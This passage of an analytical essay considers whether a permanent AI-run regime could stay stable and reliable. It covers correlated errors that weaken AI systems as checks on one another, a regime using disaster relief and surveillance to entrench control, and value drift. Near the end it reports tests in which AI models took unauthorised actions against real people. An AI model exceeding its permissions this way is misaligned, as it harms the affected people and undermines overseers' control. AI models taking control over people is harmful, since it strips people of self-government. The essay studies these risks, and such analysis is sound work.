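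Separately built AI systems might be a weaker check on one another than they seem, because today's language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

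In one study, models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. When one model graded others, it marked wrong answers as correct if it had made the same mistake, so it overrated weaker models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

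Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since people might also choose the same tempting wrong answer, and an error in the answer key would make correct answers look like shared mistakes. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that five AI systems from different builders would fail independently. A regime would have to test its systems for differences because it could not infer them from who built each one.

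### When a disaster strengthens the regime

A catastrophe could also leave an AI-run regime with firmer control than before. If its sites had the only reliable electricity and food, survivors would depend on it. Human leaders have often used disaster relief for political ends, and the regime could do the same by supplying only people who handed over their weapons or accepted closer surveillance. Its organised opponents might be dead or scattered, while it could restore its own forces from stored copies.

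But a stronger government may no longer be the same regime. If the constitution guaranteed elections and the emergency systems permanently cancelled them, the AI systems would have more power, but the original goals would be gone. This change might be harder to detect than a revolt because every site would still obey orders and nobody would be fighting.

### Can a regime adapt and stay the same?

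The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller has argued that no regime can be both permanent and able to defend itself. If its goals and methods never change, the people it oppresses will eventually find its weak points, as prey evolve ways to escape a predator that stays the same. If the regime changes fast enough to keep up with them, its values may change too, in which case it isn't permanent. A million years is about 35,000 human generations, so evolution would have time to alter the population.

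Critics reply that technology works much faster than evolution. A gene that gave its carriers 1% more surviving children would take about 1,400 generations, or 40,000 years, to spread from 1 in 10,000 people to nearly everyone. The regime would have that time to notice and respond. It might also use genetic engineering to make people more obedient. Others compare the regime to an animal's body. Bodies have kept their own cells under control for hundreds of millions of years, although that control sometimes fails, as in cancer.

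Evolution might not favour rebels, because a regime that imprisoned or killed them before they had children would be breeding people for obedience. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness, and by the tenth generation 18% of the pups were eager for human contact. A regime might instead breed people who were good at hiding their opposition, who would be most dangerous when a catastrophe interrupted its surveillance.

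Miller's argument is stronger when applied to the AI systems' goals. A regime could escape his dilemma by changing its methods while keeping its goals, as a chess program can change its tactics while still trying to win. This requires goals that stay separate from everything else the system learns. Forethought considers such a design possible but notes that human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and that AI values might be too. Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, sees good reasons to doubt that AI systems will have neatly separate values.

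Hanson's examples of long-lived cities and companies that changed their values are less worrying for the regime, since such bodies change partly because new people join with their own interests, which need not happen in a regime of copied AI systems. His claim that software "consistently rots" is more worrying for restoration. In December 2018, tens of millions of customers of O2, a British phone network, lost mobile data because a digital certificate in its Swedish supplier's software had expired, even though the software itself had not changed. A vault that opened after 50,000 years might contain many such faults.

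A regime could reduce this kind of decay by also keeping everything around the software the same, which is part of the appeal of Forethought's option of complete stagnation. Karnofsky goes further and imagines digital people in a virtual world that resets whenever something important changes. That might work inside a computer, but the regime would still have to protect the computer from the outside world, which a catastrophe could change in ways a reset would not reverse.

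### Evidence from present AI systems

Today's AI systems are much better at getting something right once than at getting it right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average score fell to 85.8%. A site that made 100 independent decisions, each with a 97% chance of being right, would have only a 5% chance of making no mistakes.

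The test probably understates how reliable the models are at ordinary work, because the researchers built it from questions that at least one model had already failed. It also tests single answers, not long tasks in which a system can check its own work. But 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. That weakness would matter at a damaged site where AI systems had to judge the situation through cameras.

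Reliability is separate from loyalty. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported that AI models took unauthorised actions against real people during one of its tests, without causing harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in models from other companies.

None of this settles how a mature regime's AI systems would behave. Companies now build models quickly and in competition with one another, but Forethought's regime would have no competitors, so it could use weaker systems that it understood well and test them for centuries. The present results show that capable systems are not automatically reliable and loyal, but they leave open whether a government with that much time could build systems that are both.

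Perfect test results today would not settle the question either, because the acceptable failure rates are so low. If an AI system passes n realistic tests without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that a regime had less than a 1 in 560 chance of falling in a super-eruption, its builders would need about 1,700 simulated eruptions without a failure. For the limit of 1 in 11,000 per severe pandemic, they would need about 33,000 simulated pandemics without a failure. An AI-run regime could carry out that many simulations, but if its AI systems also designed them, the tests might leave out dangers the systems had failed to foresee.
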